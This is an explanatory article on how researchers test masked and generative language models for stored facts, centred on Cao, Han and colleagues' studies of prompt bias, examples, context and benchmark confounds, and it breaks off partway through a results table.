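# Xianpei Han and colleagues on what language models know

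## How a language model is tested for facts

Xianpei Han is a computer scientist in the Chinese Information Processing Laboratory at the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing. According to a CV in the researcher directory X-MOL, he received his doctorate from the academy's Institute of Automation in 2010, joined the Institute of Software that year and has been a research professor there since October 2018. His early conference papers dealt with entity linking, the task of matching a name in a text to the right entry in a database. He later studied, with Boxi Cao, Hongyu Lin, Le Sun and others, whether language models hold facts or only guess well. These models, which underlie today's chatbots, learn from large amounts of text to predict words. Cao is the first author of the three main papers. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021)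 examined what determines a model's answers. A 2022 paper looked for the sources of bias in the tests, and *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the field. Han is the survey's corresponding author. According to the bibliography dblp, the survey's journal version appeared in *Machine Intelligence Research* in 2024, and Cao, Lin, Sun and Han were still publishing together in 2025.

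Suppose a model completes "Steve Jobs was born in" with "California". It may have retained the fact from its training text, or it may have produced a place name that often follows "was born in", partly because "Steve Jobs" sounds American. A user who sees only the answer cannot tell which happened. The difference matters when the user next asks about someone the training text never mentioned and the model gives a birthplace just as fluently.

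### Triples, blanks and scores

Databases of general knowledge store a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Steve Jobs, place of birth, California). Wikidata, the open companion database to Wikipedia, holds a very large number of these triples. Querying such a database with the subject and the relation returns the object. A language model has parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of entries like these. The only simple way to get a fact out of them is to put the query into words.

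How to test a language model for facts depends on the type of model. A masked language model learns by filling in hidden words, using the text on both sides of the gap. The best known is BERT, which Google released in 2018. A generative language model, such as GPT-2 or a current chatbot, learns to predict the next word from the words before it. To test a masked model, a tester writes "Steve Jobs was born in ___", with a special symbol in place of the blank. The blank can be anywhere in the sentence for a masked model, but it has to come at the end for a generative one.

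Each query combines a person's name with the prompt "was born in", which expresses the relation and stays the same for every person in the test. For a subject x and a prompt t, the model assigns each word y in its vocabulary a probability P(y | x, t), and the word with the highest probability counts as its answer. Precision at 1 is the share of queries for which that answer matches the object in the triple. If the correct object, "California", comes second, the query scores zero. Testers usually compute this share for each relation and then average over relations, so a relation with 300 facts weighs as much as one with 1,000.

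### LAMA and the hope of replacing databases

The LAMA benchmark, short for Language Model Analysis, made this procedure standard. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) built it at Facebook AI Research and University College London and presented it in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. Its largest part, T-REx, contains about 34,000 Wikidata triples from 41 relations, with at most 1,000 facts per relation. The team wrote one template by hand for each relation and inserted the subjects. Smaller parts cover birth and death data from Wikipedia, common-sense statements, and 305 quiz-like questions rewritten as sentences with a gap. All answers are single tokens, the units into which a model splits text, which allows "California" but rules out "San Francisco". Each model ranked the same vocabulary of about 21,000 tokens.

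A model counts as knowing a fact if it fills the gap correctly. By that measure, BERT-large, the larger of the two standard BERT versions, knew 32.3% of the T-REx facts. It did far better on one-to-one relations such as capitals (74.5%) than on relations where many subjects share many objects (24.3%). On a separate set of 2,937 birthplaces, it got 16.1% right.

The comparison with a database built the traditional way drew attention. Petroni and colleagues gave Wikipedia sentences known to state the test facts to an existing relation extractor, a program that reads sentences and outputs triples. When the extractor had to match names to entries by spelling alone, the database scored 6.1%. With an oracle that supplied the matches, it scored 33.8%, but the oracle was generous, because the database could return the right object even if the extractor had pulled the wrong subject or object out of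 the sentence. BERT-large, with no training for the task, came within two points of the higher score. Petroni and colleagues concluded that language models "might become a viable alternative to traditional knowledge bases" extracted from text. Language models are attractive for this purpose because nobody has to design a schema or label data and, as Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023) point out in *Give Me the Facts!*, people could query them in ordinary language.

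In the same results table, a method that ignores the subject and always gives the relation's most frequent answer in the test data scores 22.0%, because some answers are very common. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, found that more than half of the native-language queries have the answer "French". They therefore also computed accuracy for each distinct answer and averaged those figures, so that always guessing the most common answer no longer scores well. On this measure, the constant guess fell to 2.2% and BERT-large to 25.7%. So BERT-large was doing more than repeating one common answer per relation, though this does not settle whether it recalled facts or made better-informed guesses. Petroni and colleagues had warned that BERT might have learned which names occur together without understanding the sentences.

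### Three ways to write a prompt

Petroni and colleagues wrote their prompts by hand and acknowledged that other wordings did better or worse. They therefore argued that a LAMA score is a lower bound on what a model has learned. A model that learned a birthplace from "the birthplace of Steve Jobs is California" may fail on a prompt that uses "was born in", so the test would miss a fact the model has learned. Other groups tried to tighten the bound by finding better prompts.

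Jiang and colleagues mined prompts from text. They collected Wikipedia sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a known triple and kept the words in between, so that "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" yields "was born in". When the words that express the relation are elsewhere, as in "the capital of France is Paris", they used the sentence's grammatical structure to extract the right phrase. They also paraphrased prompts by translating them into German and back. They then tested each candidate on a separate set of facts and kept the most accurate one for each relation, which raised BERT-large's accuracy from 32.3% to 39.4%. Even small changes in wording could make a large difference. Replacing "plays in" with "plays at" in the prompt for an athlete's position raised accuracy by 23 points.

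In *AutoPrompt* (2020), Shin, Razeghi and colleagues dropped the requirement that a prompt be readable. Their program starts with placeholder symbols between the subject and the blank. It then estimates which words would most raise the probability of the correct answers on a batch of training facts. To do this, it uses the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would alter the output. It tests the best candidates, keeps the most effective one and repeats. For an athlete's position, it produced "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive". On T-REx, such prompts raised the score of BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, from 31.1% to 43.3%.

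The averages hide how uneven the gains were. These are some of the BERT-base scores that Shin and colleagues list, as precision at 1 in percent:

| Relation | Handwritten prompt | Handwritten | Mined or paraphrased | Automatic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | X was born in Y | 21.1 | 20.9 | 19.9 |
| Capital of | X is the capital of Y | 73.9 | 59.8 | 40.2 |
| Citizenship | X is Y citizen | 0.0 | 41.5 | 46.7 |
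| Religion | X is affiliated with the Y religion | 0.6 | 59.8 | 75.3 |
| Position played | X plays in Y position | 0.5 | 23.7 | 41.7 |

Where the handwritten prompt was plain English, searching for a better one either did not improve the results or made them worse. The score for citizenship was probably zero because the expected answer is a country, such as "Japan", where English would use "Japanese". Cases like this support the argument that the test gives a lower bound on what a model knows, since it can mark a model wrong even when the model knows the fact.

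But the argument also assumes that a prompt can only draw out knowledge and never supply answers. To prevent prompts from supplying answers, Shin and colleagues barred proper nouns and known answers from them. They still reported that with unbalanced training data, the prompts often just made the most common answer more likely. If that happens widely, a higher score may reflect a default guess that happens to be right more often, and the score is no longer a lower bound on what the model knows. Cao and colleagues tested for this in 2021 on all three kinds of prompt.

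### Reading the activations instead

The methods described so far are prompt-based probing, which uses only the model's output. Researchers can also look at the activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes a text. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the usual method. The researcher leaves the language model unchanged, records its activations for many inputs, and trains a second, smaller program, the probe, to predict some property from them. For birthplaces, the researcher would record BERT's activations for the names of many people, train the probe on most of them, and check whether it predicts "California" for Steve Jobs, who was left out of the training. Most of this work has been about grammar, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb.

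A probe is itself trained, so a high score may mean either that the model's activations carry the property or that the probe learned the task from its training data. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict it. Random labels reflect nothing about language, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. On activations from ELMo, a model slightly older than BERT, a small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels. A simpler linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 4.5 points for the network and 26.0 for the linear probe, which makes the linear probe's result better evidence about ELMo.

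This check is still standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for interpreting networks, presents it as the baseline for a probe's accuracy. *Excess Separability* (2026) adds that a failed probe is only weak evidence that the property is absent. Belinkov stresses that even when a probe is selective, the language model may never use the information the probe can detect.

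Handwritten prompts avoid the first problem because the test involves no training. Automatically searched prompts partly reintroduce it, because a prompt fitted to many known facts can encode some information about which answers are common. Shin and colleagues fitted theirs to as many as 1,000 facts per relation.

### Doubts before 2021

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) soon questioned the LAMA results in *E-BERT*, noting that many answers can be guessed from the subject's name. BERT correctly gives French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but it gives Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. To measure the effect, they first deleted every query whose answer appears in the subject's name, such as one about the maker of the Apple Watch. Then, for relations such as birthplace and native language, they prompted BERT for the place or language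 in which the person's first or last name is common, and deleted the query if the correct answer was among the top three predictions. BERT-large's score fell from 30.6% on the full set to 23.0% on the remaining queries.

Although BERT may have stored some of the facts in the deleted queries, those queries were especially easy only for a model that received the names. Poerner and colleagues showed this with a version of BERT-base that received a vector standing for the person or thing in place of the name. Its score fell by less than one point on the reduced set, while ordinary BERT-base's fell by nine. About a quarter of BERT-large's score therefore depended on helpful names, and stored facts could explain the rest.

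Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, added "not" to the LAMA sentences. BERT-large completes both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". Across most of LAMA, negating a sentence barely changed the model's ranking of possible answers, with rank correlations of about 0.85 to 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. But the top answer stayed the same in at most 54% of cases in any part of the benchmark, and in only 20% for birthplaces. The result was clearer in their second experiment, which put a wrong but plausible answer before queries that BERT-large had answered correctly. The model correctly completes "Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of ___" with "Moscow", but changes its answer to "Kiev" when "Kiev?" comes first. A person who knew where Alexine was born would hardly do the same. On the 386 birthplaces in this test,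 precision dropped by 99.5 points.

Kassner and Schütze also criticized the LAMA benchmark for not letting a model decline to answer or say that it does not know. The model always has a most probable word, and the scoring treats a guess the same as a confident recollection. This defect matters for honesty, in the sense of not presenting a guess as knowledge. Kassner and Schütze looked for a probability threshold that would separate valid answers from the invalid ones that negated sentences produced, but found none that worked across queries.

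All these models are small and old by today's standards. BERT-large has 340 million parameters and was trained on 3.3 billion words of Wikipedia and books, so we can learn almost nothing from its scores about how many facts a current chatbot holds. Scores are also hard to interpret for much larger models. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested generative models on multiple-choice questions and reworded the correct answer and the wrong options separately. When only the wrong options were reworded, which doesn't change the knowledge a question requires, accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell by 12 to 13% in models of one to eight billion parameters. The most capable current models were also sensitive to phrasing, with small but clearly visible gaps.

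## How prompts, examples and context shape a model's answers

In their 2021 study, Cao and colleagues examined what determines the word a masked language model puts in the blank. They queried BERT-large with a prompt alone, with solved examples before the prompt, and with a passage of text before the prompt, then repeated the experiments on RoBERTa-large, a later masked model. They concluded that masked models could not serve as reliable knowledge bases, because much of their accuracy came from sources other than stored facts.

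### Prompts

If a model recalls facts, its mix of answers should change when the mix of facts changes. To test this, Cao and colleagues built a second test set, WIKI-UNI, in which every answer to a relation occurs equally often. They kept LAMA's 41 relations, randomly drew 50,000 Wikidata triples with one-token answers for each, and discarded those whose answer was missing from the model's vocabulary. Within each relation, they found the median number of triples per answer, dropped every answer with fewer, and randomly removed triples from the rest until each answer had exactly the median number. If the median for birthplaces were 20, they would keep 20 of London's triples and drop a town with three. The set has about 70,000 facts, twice as many as LAMA.

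With handwritten prompts, BERT-large answered 30.36% of LAMA queries correctly but only 16.47% of WIKI-UNI queries. Its answers hardly adapted to WIKI-UNI. The five most common correct answers to a relation cover 7.78% of WIKI-UNI queries on average, but the model gave one of its own five most frequent answers to 52.18% of them, compared with 57.93% on LAMA. For more than half of the relations, the correlation between the model's answer distributions on the two sets exceeded 0.8, whether the prompts were handwritten, mined or automatically searched.

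In the next experiment, Cao and colleagues masked the subject as well as the answer. They gave BERT-large prompts such as "___ was born in ___" and recorded its probabilities for the second blank, which could depend only on the wording. In more than half of the relations, these probabilities correlated above 0.6 with the model's predictions on WIKI-UNI, where it did see the subjects. The team calls this "guided guessing", meaning that the prompt sets a default distribution of answers and the subject shifts it moderately.

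This casts doubt on the better prompts that other groups had found, since they may score higher only because their default answers resemble the answers in the test. Cao and colleagues measured the resemblance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each answer, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the first distribution. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. The divergence between the subject-free predictions and LAMA's correct answers was 12.27 for handwritten prompts, 10.40 for mined ones and 10.27 for automatically searched ones. Precision rose as the divergence fell, from 30.36% to 39.49% and 40.36%.

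Three averages are thin evidence for a rule, but some individual relations are striking:

| Relation | Handwritten prompt | Precision (%) | KL | Mined prompt | Precision (%) | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work location | X used to work in Y | 11.01 | 19.07 | X was born in Y | 40.25 | 2.21 |
| Citizenship | X is Y citizen | 0.00 | 24.67 | X returned to Y | 43.58 | 6.32 |
| Instance of | X is a Y | 30.15 | 22.98 | X is a small Y | 52.60 | 13.98 |

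Asking where a person was born is not a natural way to find out where that person worked. Cao and colleagues conclude that the search for prompts had optimized the fit between prompt and test set. *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2023) supports this conclusion by showing that, with the subject masked, automatically tuned prompts biased predictions toward some answers more strongly than LAMA's handwritten prompts did.

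### Examples

A query can be preceded by solved examples, as in "Obama was born in Hawaii. Steve Jobs was born in ___". For each LAMA query, Cao and colleagues drew ten examples of the same relation at random, leaving out any that contained the right answer. Precision rose from 30.36% to 36.23%. The examples corrected 11.81% of the answers and changed 5.94% from right to wrong.

To see which errors the examples had corrected, the team needed to know what type of answer each relation takes. Wikidata sorts its entries into classes and those classes into broader ones. For example, Chicago is classed as a big city, and big cities are classed as cities. For each relation, a program collected the correct answers in LAMA and all the classes above them. It ordered the classes from narrow to broad and chose the first that covered more than 80% of the answers. The result was "city" for work location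 and "sovereign state" for citizenship.

Nine relations gained more than ten points from the examples, and in each, at least 85% of the corrections changed the type of the answer. The team then ranked only the candidates of the right type, such as cities for a birthplace. If examples helped the model recall a fact, the right answer should move up. It moved up for 33.05% of queries, stayed in place for 35.47% and moved down for 31.47%. The mean reciprocal rank, which counts 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on, rose from 0.491 to 0.494. So the examples helped BERT-large give the right type of answer, but hardly helped it choose among answers of that type.

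Examples help little when the prompt already makes the answer type clear, and they can lower precision. Precision fell for 16 of the 41 relations. For place of birth it fell by 6.25 points, although the share of answers that were cities rose by 4.34 points. Whenever the examples turned a correct birthplace into a wrong answer, the wrong answer was of the same type. RoBERTa-large gained about as much on average, from 23.65% to 29.78%, but it lost far more on some relations, falling by 39.44 points for "capital of" and 49.63 for manufacturers.

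These results also suggest a more favorable view of the mined prompts, though Cao and colleagues do not make this connection. "Used to work in" can be completed with words such as "advertising" as well as with cities. Ten examples raised the share of cities among BERT-large's answers by 70.55 points, so at most 30% can have been cities before. They also raised precision by 26.10 points, to about 37%, close to the 40.25% achieved with the mined prompt "was born in". For citizenship, the examples brought precision to 43.37%, almost the same as with the mined prompt "returned to". None of the examples contained the right answer. Much of the apparent over-fitting in these two cases may therefore be the legitimate effect of a prompt that makes it clearer that the answer should be a city or a country. Testing the mined prompts on WIKI-UNI would separate the two effects, but the study reports WIKI-UNI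 precision only for the handwritten prompts.

### Supplied context

Many current systems search for documents and hand them to the model along with the question. Cao and colleagues tested an early form of this. For each query, a search program looked up a Wikipedia document using the subject and relation, and the team put its first paragraph before the prompt. They scored the queries separately by whether the paragraph contained the answer, and then ran them again with the answer masked in the paragraph. Precision in percent was as follows:

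| Queries | BERT-large, prompt alone | BERT-large, with paragraph | RoBERTa-large, prompt alone | RoBERTa-large, with paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in paragraph | 34.83 | 64.13 | 27.95 | 52.05 |
| Answer not in paragraph | 25.37 | 23.26 | 18.95 | 14.72 |
| All queries | 30.36 | 41.44 | 23.65 | 31.44 |
| All queries, answer masked | 30.36 | 35.66 | 23.65 | 24.44 |

A little under half of the paragraphs contained the answer, and the whole gain came from those. The others made both models slightly worse. One would expect this pattern if the models copy the answer from the text.

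BERT-large kept 5.30 of its 11.08-point gain even when Cao and colleagues masked the answer in the paragraph. They attribute this to implicit leakage, meaning that the model can still infer the answer from the rest of the paragraph. They tested this by having the model fill in the masked word in the paragraph itself. The masked paragraph raised precision on the original query by 21.24 points when the model filled in the word correctly, which it did in 60.23% of these cases, and by 6.99 points when it did not.

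With the answer masked, RoBERTa-large kept only 0.79 points of its 7.79-point gain, about a tenth, while BERT-large kept about half. The study describes its conclusions as similar for both models, which is true when the answer is visible but much less so when it is masked. Part of the difference comes from paragraphs that never contained the answer, which lowered RoBERTa-large's score by twice as many points as BERT-large's. For the remaining queries alone, the study's combined figures imply that masking leaves roughly half of BERT-large's gain and 30% of RoBERTa-large's. Implicit leakage therefore explains more of BERT-large's gain than of RoBERTa-large's.

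"Leakage" may also be too strong a word. A model can restore a masked birthplace because the paragraph hints at it, or because the model has stored the fact and the paragraph helps the model recall it. With no paragraph, BERT-large correctly answered 39.58% of the queries in the restorable group, compared with 28.84% in the other group. The experiment cannot separate hints from recall, but a test with paragraphs about invented people could, because a model has no stored facts about them.

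### How much knowledge remains

The fall from 30.36% to 16.47% is the study's best-known result, and it is easy to overinterpret. The following objections go beyond what Cao and colleagues discuss.

Always giving the most common answer would score about 22% on LAMA but only 1.68% on WIKI-UNI. BERT-large beats this baseline by about 8 points on LAMA and almost 15 on WIKI-UNI, which a model that ignored the subject could not do. It surely uses the subject partly to recall stored knowledge, and probably also to guess the answer from the subject's name, as Poerner and colleagues had shown for LAMA. The procedure for building WIKI-UNI includes no step that removes revealing names.

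The two sets may also differ in difficulty. LAMA's triples come from a collection that matches Wikidata facts to Wikipedia text, on which BERT was trained. WIKI-UNI's come straight from Wikidata, with no check that they appear in any text. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) point out in *BEAR* that random draws from Wikidata over-represent obscure entries. Their example is from LAMA, where small islands near Antarctica make "Antarctica" the answer to 72% of the continent queries, but the problem should be at least as bad in WIKI-UNI. They also criticize WIKI-UNI because seven of its 41 relations hold more than half of its facts. Their own test has balanced answers, similar numbers of facts per relation and a preference for well-known entries, and it works for both masked and generative models. An unknown part of the 14-point drop therefore reflects harder facts.

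Similar overall distributions of answers do not show that every answer is a guess. Suppose a model can recall 15 birthplaces out of 100 and falls back on a few big cities for the other 85. The distribution of its answers will be much the same on any test set and will correlate strongly with the distribution when the subject is masked, even though 15 of the answers are recalled.

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, sorted individual answers by whether the model had recalled a fact, used a shortcut or guessed. They began with 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL, a generative model, completes correctly and that other researchers had treated as known. The model had probably relied on a shortcut, such as a revealing name, for 510 of these, and 365 concerned subjects probably too obscure for it to have memorised. They then built stricter collections,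 in which an answer counts as recall only if it is correct, survives rewording, concerns a popular subject and shows no sign of a name or prompt shortcut. GPT-2 XL met these criteria for 191 facts and Llama 2 13B, a newer and larger model, for 601. Saynova and colleagues chose strict thresholds to get clean examples, so these counts do not estimate how much the models know. Inside the models, recall depended on middle layers of the network, while guesses and shortcuts depended on late layers at the last word of the prompt.

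How much a prompt's wording affects the answer depends on the model. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, counted which answers occur most often with a given wording, and with a given subject, in BERT's training text. They allowed only answers that fit the relation, so differences in answer type could not affect the comparison. They estimate that BERT-large is 9.27 percentage points more likely to give an answer if it is the one that occurs most often with the wording, and 19.81 points more likely if it is the one that occurs most often with the subject. In a smaller RoBERTa that they trained themselves, the wording had the larger effect, at 16.62 points against 5.83 for the subject. The estimates assume that no unmeasured factor affects both the word counts and the answers, which nobody can verify.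 If they are about right, "prompt-biased" describes only part of BERT-large's behaviour. The larger effect, from the subject, isn't necessarily evidence of knowledge, since a model may place Barack Obama's birth in Chicago just because the two names often appear together.

### Generative models

Cao and colleagues left generative models for later work. Kalo and Fichtel (2022) tested them a year later with *KAMEL*, which covers 234 Wikidata relations. It allows answers of any length, accepts alternative names such as "USA", and includes numerical answers. Some questions have several right answers, so Kalo and Fichtel report F1, a score that combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of right answers it gives. The largest model they tested, OPT-13b, scored 52.90% on LAMA with ten examples but 17.62% on KAMEL. On the 40 relations that the two tests share, it scored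 23.99%.

KAMEL's answers are still lopsided. Always picking a relation's most frequent answer scores 9.7%, and OPT-13b reached 93% on animal breeds because most of the animals are Thoroughbred racehorses. OPT-13b's overall score on KAMEL rose from 10.92% with one example to 16.32% with five, but only to 17.62% with ten. A few examples seem to be enough to show what an answer should look like. A model can still give the right type of answer and get the fact wrong. For birth years, every model always produced a valid four-digit year, but OPT-13b was off by 59 years on average.

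Two later experiments with larger models suggest that examples do more than set the answer's format when they have to convey the question. Wu, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, presented at a conference in March 2025, first used an ordinary prompt to ask Llama 2 7B for one Nobel laureate's birth year. Adding two examples made the model give the correct year immediately, even when the years in the examples were false, so on this one fact the examples only set the format. Wu and colleagues then dropped the prompt and listed bare pairs, as in "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein". The models needed many examples, typically up to 50, and false years in the list sharply lowered the probability of correct answers nearby.

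Across 12 relations and four models, these lists reached an accuracy of 0.61, compared with 0.45 for handwritten prompts without examples. When the models only had to choose among 100 answers to the same relation, which fixes the answer type, accuracy was 0.78 with the lists and 0.71 with the handwritten prompts. The advantage shrank by more than half, so type and format still account for much of the effect of examples. The rest may come from showing more precisely which relation is meant. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) likewise found that examples that fit only one relation beat ambiguous ones when the prompt did not name the relation. Even without examples, the accuracy of 0.71 was far above the 0.01 expected from random choice. The models could evidently tell entities of the same type apart, although names that hint at the answer may also have helped.

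The finding about context has held up well in small generative models. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) tested nanochat models, whose training text is public, on questions whose answers occur in that text. On real search queries, a model with 1.9 billion parameters answered 22.6% correctly with no passage supplied. A passage containing the answer raised this to 49.2%, and an irrelevant passage lowered it to 19.4%. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly reports that whether the supplied text contained the answer predicted response quality better than the usual measures of search quality did.

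Stored knowledge still matters even when the prompt contains the answer. The same nanochat version was given another set of questions, which people had written about Wikipedia passages, along with the original passages. It got 74.0% right when its training text also contained the answer and 68.0% when it did not. A model that only copied from the passage would show no gap if the two groups of questions were equally hard, though questions whose answers are missing from the training text may be harder.

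The benefit of context can disappear with more capable models. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Retrieved guidelines lowered the score on a health benchmark by 0.01 for a model with 4 billion parameters and by 0.10 for one with 33 billion. The paper suggests that a large model already holds most of the answers, so a retrieved passage adds little and distracts it.

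Instructions can affect a model's answers more than its stored knowledge or the passages it is given. The model in *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) answered 83.7% of questions about well-known entities correctly without any passages. When it received true but irrelevant passages and was told to answer only from them, it declined to answer any of the 147 questions. BERT-large had no way to decline, and an irrelevant paragraph lowered its score by only two points. A current model's low score with context is therefore weak evidence of what it has stored, unless we also know how it was told to use the context.

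## How wording, names and training data shape a model's score

Researchers often use tests like LAMA to rank models. In *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022) found that the wording of the prompt, the names in the query, and the text each model learned from distort some models' scores more than others', which can make the ranking wrong.

In ordinary machine learning, researchers train competing methods on the same data and test them on new data of the same kind. But each language model comes with its own training text, so a comparison of BERT with GPT-2 compares their training text as well as their designs.

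### A diagram of causes

Cao and colleagues describe the problem with a causal diagram, a drawing in which an arrow from one item to another means that the first affects the second. Suppose the pupils of one school do best in a geography exam. The school may teach well, or the examiner may have taken the questions from the textbook the school uses. In the second case, the textbook affects both the lessons and the exam, which links the school to the score even if it teaches no better than other schools. A link that runs from the supposed cause back along an arrow to a common cause, and from there to the result, is called a backdoor path.

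In the diagram for LAMA, the route of interest runs from the model, through the model's combination with a prompt, to the score. Three backdoor paths also connect the model with the score:

| Name of the bias | Backdoor path |
|---|---|
| Prompt preference | model ← training text ← habits of language → prompt → model with prompt → score |
| Instance verbalization | model ← training text ← habits of language → names in the queries → score |
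| Sample disparity | model ← training text ← choice of sources → choice of test facts → queries → score |

### Prompts

Cao and colleagues tested prompts on BERT-large, RoBERTa-large, GPT2-xl (the largest GPT-2) and BART-large, a model that learned by restoring damaged text. They kept 32 LAMA relations, leaving out those in which one subject can have several right answers, and collected at least five prompts for each relation that they judged equal in meaning. On the relation for languages a person speaks, BERT-large scored 3.90% with one prompt and 65.44% with another. BART-large ranged from 0.22% to 71.94%.

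Averaged over all relations, precision at 1 in percent was as follows:

| Model | LAMA's prompts | Worst prompts | Best prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 39.08 | 23.45 | 46.73 |
| RoBERTa-large | 32.27 | 15.64 | 41.35 |
| BART-large | 27.68 | 16.21 | 38.93 |
| GPT2-xl | 24.19 | 11.19 | 33.52 |

With its worst prompts, BERT-large scored below the ordinary score of all three other models. The models' ranks were unstable on 31 of the 32 relations (96.88%). Across four prompts for "owned by", three different models ranked first and three different models ranked last. The 96.88% figure probably includes many swaps between models with nearly equal scores, so it doesn't mean that the rankings were random.

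A tester who happened to pick the worst prompt would conclude that BERT-large knows almost nothing about which languages people speak. Cao and colleagues therefore warn that scores can understate a model's ability as well as overstate it. The best prompt can also mislead, since their 2021 study showed that a prompt can score well because its default answers suit the test.

### Names

LAMA uses one default name for each person or place. Cao and colleagues took up to five names for each subject from Wikidata and checked whether the model's answer stayed the same. BERT-large gives Washington as the capital of "the U.S." but Chicago as the capital of "America", and Beijing for "China" but Bangkok for "Cathay", an old name for China. On average, each of the four models gave the same answer under every name for fewer than 40% of the facts.

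This measure counts unchanged answers whether they are right or wrong. BERT-large places the birth of "Einstein" in Berlin and that of "Albert Einstein" in Vienna. He was born in Ulm, so the new name replaced one wrong answer with another. For the capital of the United States, BERT-large gives the right answer under one name and a wrong answer under the other. Some of the alternative names are also poor choices, since "America" can mean two continents and few modern texts use "Cathay". Answers do change with the name, but the measure does not show how many facts a model knows under only one name.

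### Training text

GPT-2 scores lower than BERT on LAMA, and earlier researchers had taken this as a sign that models of its type are worse at producing facts. But BERT's training text included Wikipedia, from which LAMA's sentences come, and GPT-2's did not. To measure the effect, Cao and colleagues trained both models further on 99,000 sentences. They mixed the Wikipedia sentences that accompany LAMA's facts with web text of the kind used to train GPT-2, and varied the proportions:

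| LAMA's Wikipedia text in the mix | BERT-base (%) | GPT2-base (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 37.13 | 16.88 | 20.25 |
| 0% | 30.54 | 15.22 | 15.32 |
| 20% | 35.77 | 22.02 | 13.75 |
| 100% | 40.15 | 26.82 | 13.33 |

The gap between BERT-base and GPT2-base was about a third smaller after both models had trained on LAMA's own Wikipedia text, but most of that narrowing also occurred without any Wikipedia text. Training on web text lowered BERT-base's score by 6.59 points and GPT2-base's by only 1.66, which reduced the gap to 15.32 points. Replacing the web text with LAMA's sentences helped both models, so it narrowed the gap by only two more points.

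The experiment leaves little doubt that a LAMA score depends on the training text. It does not show how much of the remaining 13 points comes from the models' design, because three passes over 99,000 sentences are not equivalent to BERT's original training on Wikipedia.

Whether this dependence is a bias depends on what the tester wants to know. If the tester needs a model that can answer questions about Wikipedia facts, training on Wikipedia is an advantage, and BERT's higher score reflects it. But the same advantage is misleading when the tester wants to know whether masked models store facts better than generative ones. Cao and colleagues urge testers to decide whether they are assessing the architecture, the training text or both.

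### Averaging over prompts and names

One can block a backdoor path by holding fixed something that lies on it, measuring the result, repeating this for its other possible values and averaging. Cao and colleagues do this with prompts and queries:

P(E | do(M = m), R = r) = Σₚ Σₓ P(p, x) · P(E | m, r, p, x)

Here m is the model, r the relation, p a prompt, x the queries with a particular choice of names, and E the performance. The last term, P(E | m, r, p, x), is the result of one ordinary test with that prompt and those names. The weight P(p, x) is how common that combination is in natural use, regardless of the model being tested. The expression do(M = m) means we want the effect of choosing model m, without the accidental links that come with its training text. Since nobody can list every prompt and name, Cao and colleagues sample both and weight all combinations equally.

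Take an invented test on capitals, with two prompts and two kinds of country name:

| Prompt | Name of the country | Model A (%) | Model B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | common | 60 | 50 |
| The capital of X is | official | 40 | 45 |
| X has its government in | common | 30 | 40 |
| X has its government in | official | 10 | 35 |
| Average with equal weights | | 35 | 42.5 |

A tester who uses only the first combination ranks A ahead, but B leads when all four are weighted equally. If 70% of real questions look like the first row and 10% like each of the others, A scores 0.7 × 60 + 0.1 × (40 + 30 + 10) = 50 and B scores 0.7 × 50 + 0.1 × (45 + 40 + 35) = 47, so A leads again. Cao and colleagues say they assume equal weights without loss of generality. The formula does accept any weights, but the ranking can depend on which weights are chosen.

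To test the method, they ranked eight models on 1,000 random selections of 20 relations and counted how often the most common complete ranking appeared. It appeared in 25.5% of the selections with LAMA's own prompts and names, in 5.5% with prompts and names drawn at random each time, and in 68.5% with averaging. Eight models can be ranked in 40,320 orders, so 68.5% is high agreement.

A consistent ranking can still be inaccurate. For example, ranking the models by file size would produce the same order all 1,000 times. An average of many noisy results varies less than a single result, whether or not it is close to the truth, and the study has no independent measure of what the models know. Cao and colleagues say they did not set out to create a universally correct test.

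Averaging also does little to remove the effect of the training text. In principle, x should range over all the facts one could ask about, but the sampling only changes the names in facts already in LAMA, so a model trained on Wikipedia keeps its advantage whichever names are used.

### Training on false facts

Many researchers had assumed that the facts in a model's training data also help it with other language tasks. Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Does the Correctness of Factual Knowledge Matter...?*, tested this by making the facts false. They took 14.5 million Wikipedia paragraphs and replaced people, places and organizations in 93.08% of them. One version swapped in entities of the same type, as in "Bill Gates is the CEO of Apple". Another used a different type, as in "Microsoft is the CEO of Apple". They trained a BERT-base from scratch on each version and on the original, then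 trained all three further for each task, with five random starting points. These are some of the average scores:

| Test | True text | Same-type swaps | Other-type swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 28.18 | 11.62 | 10.34 |
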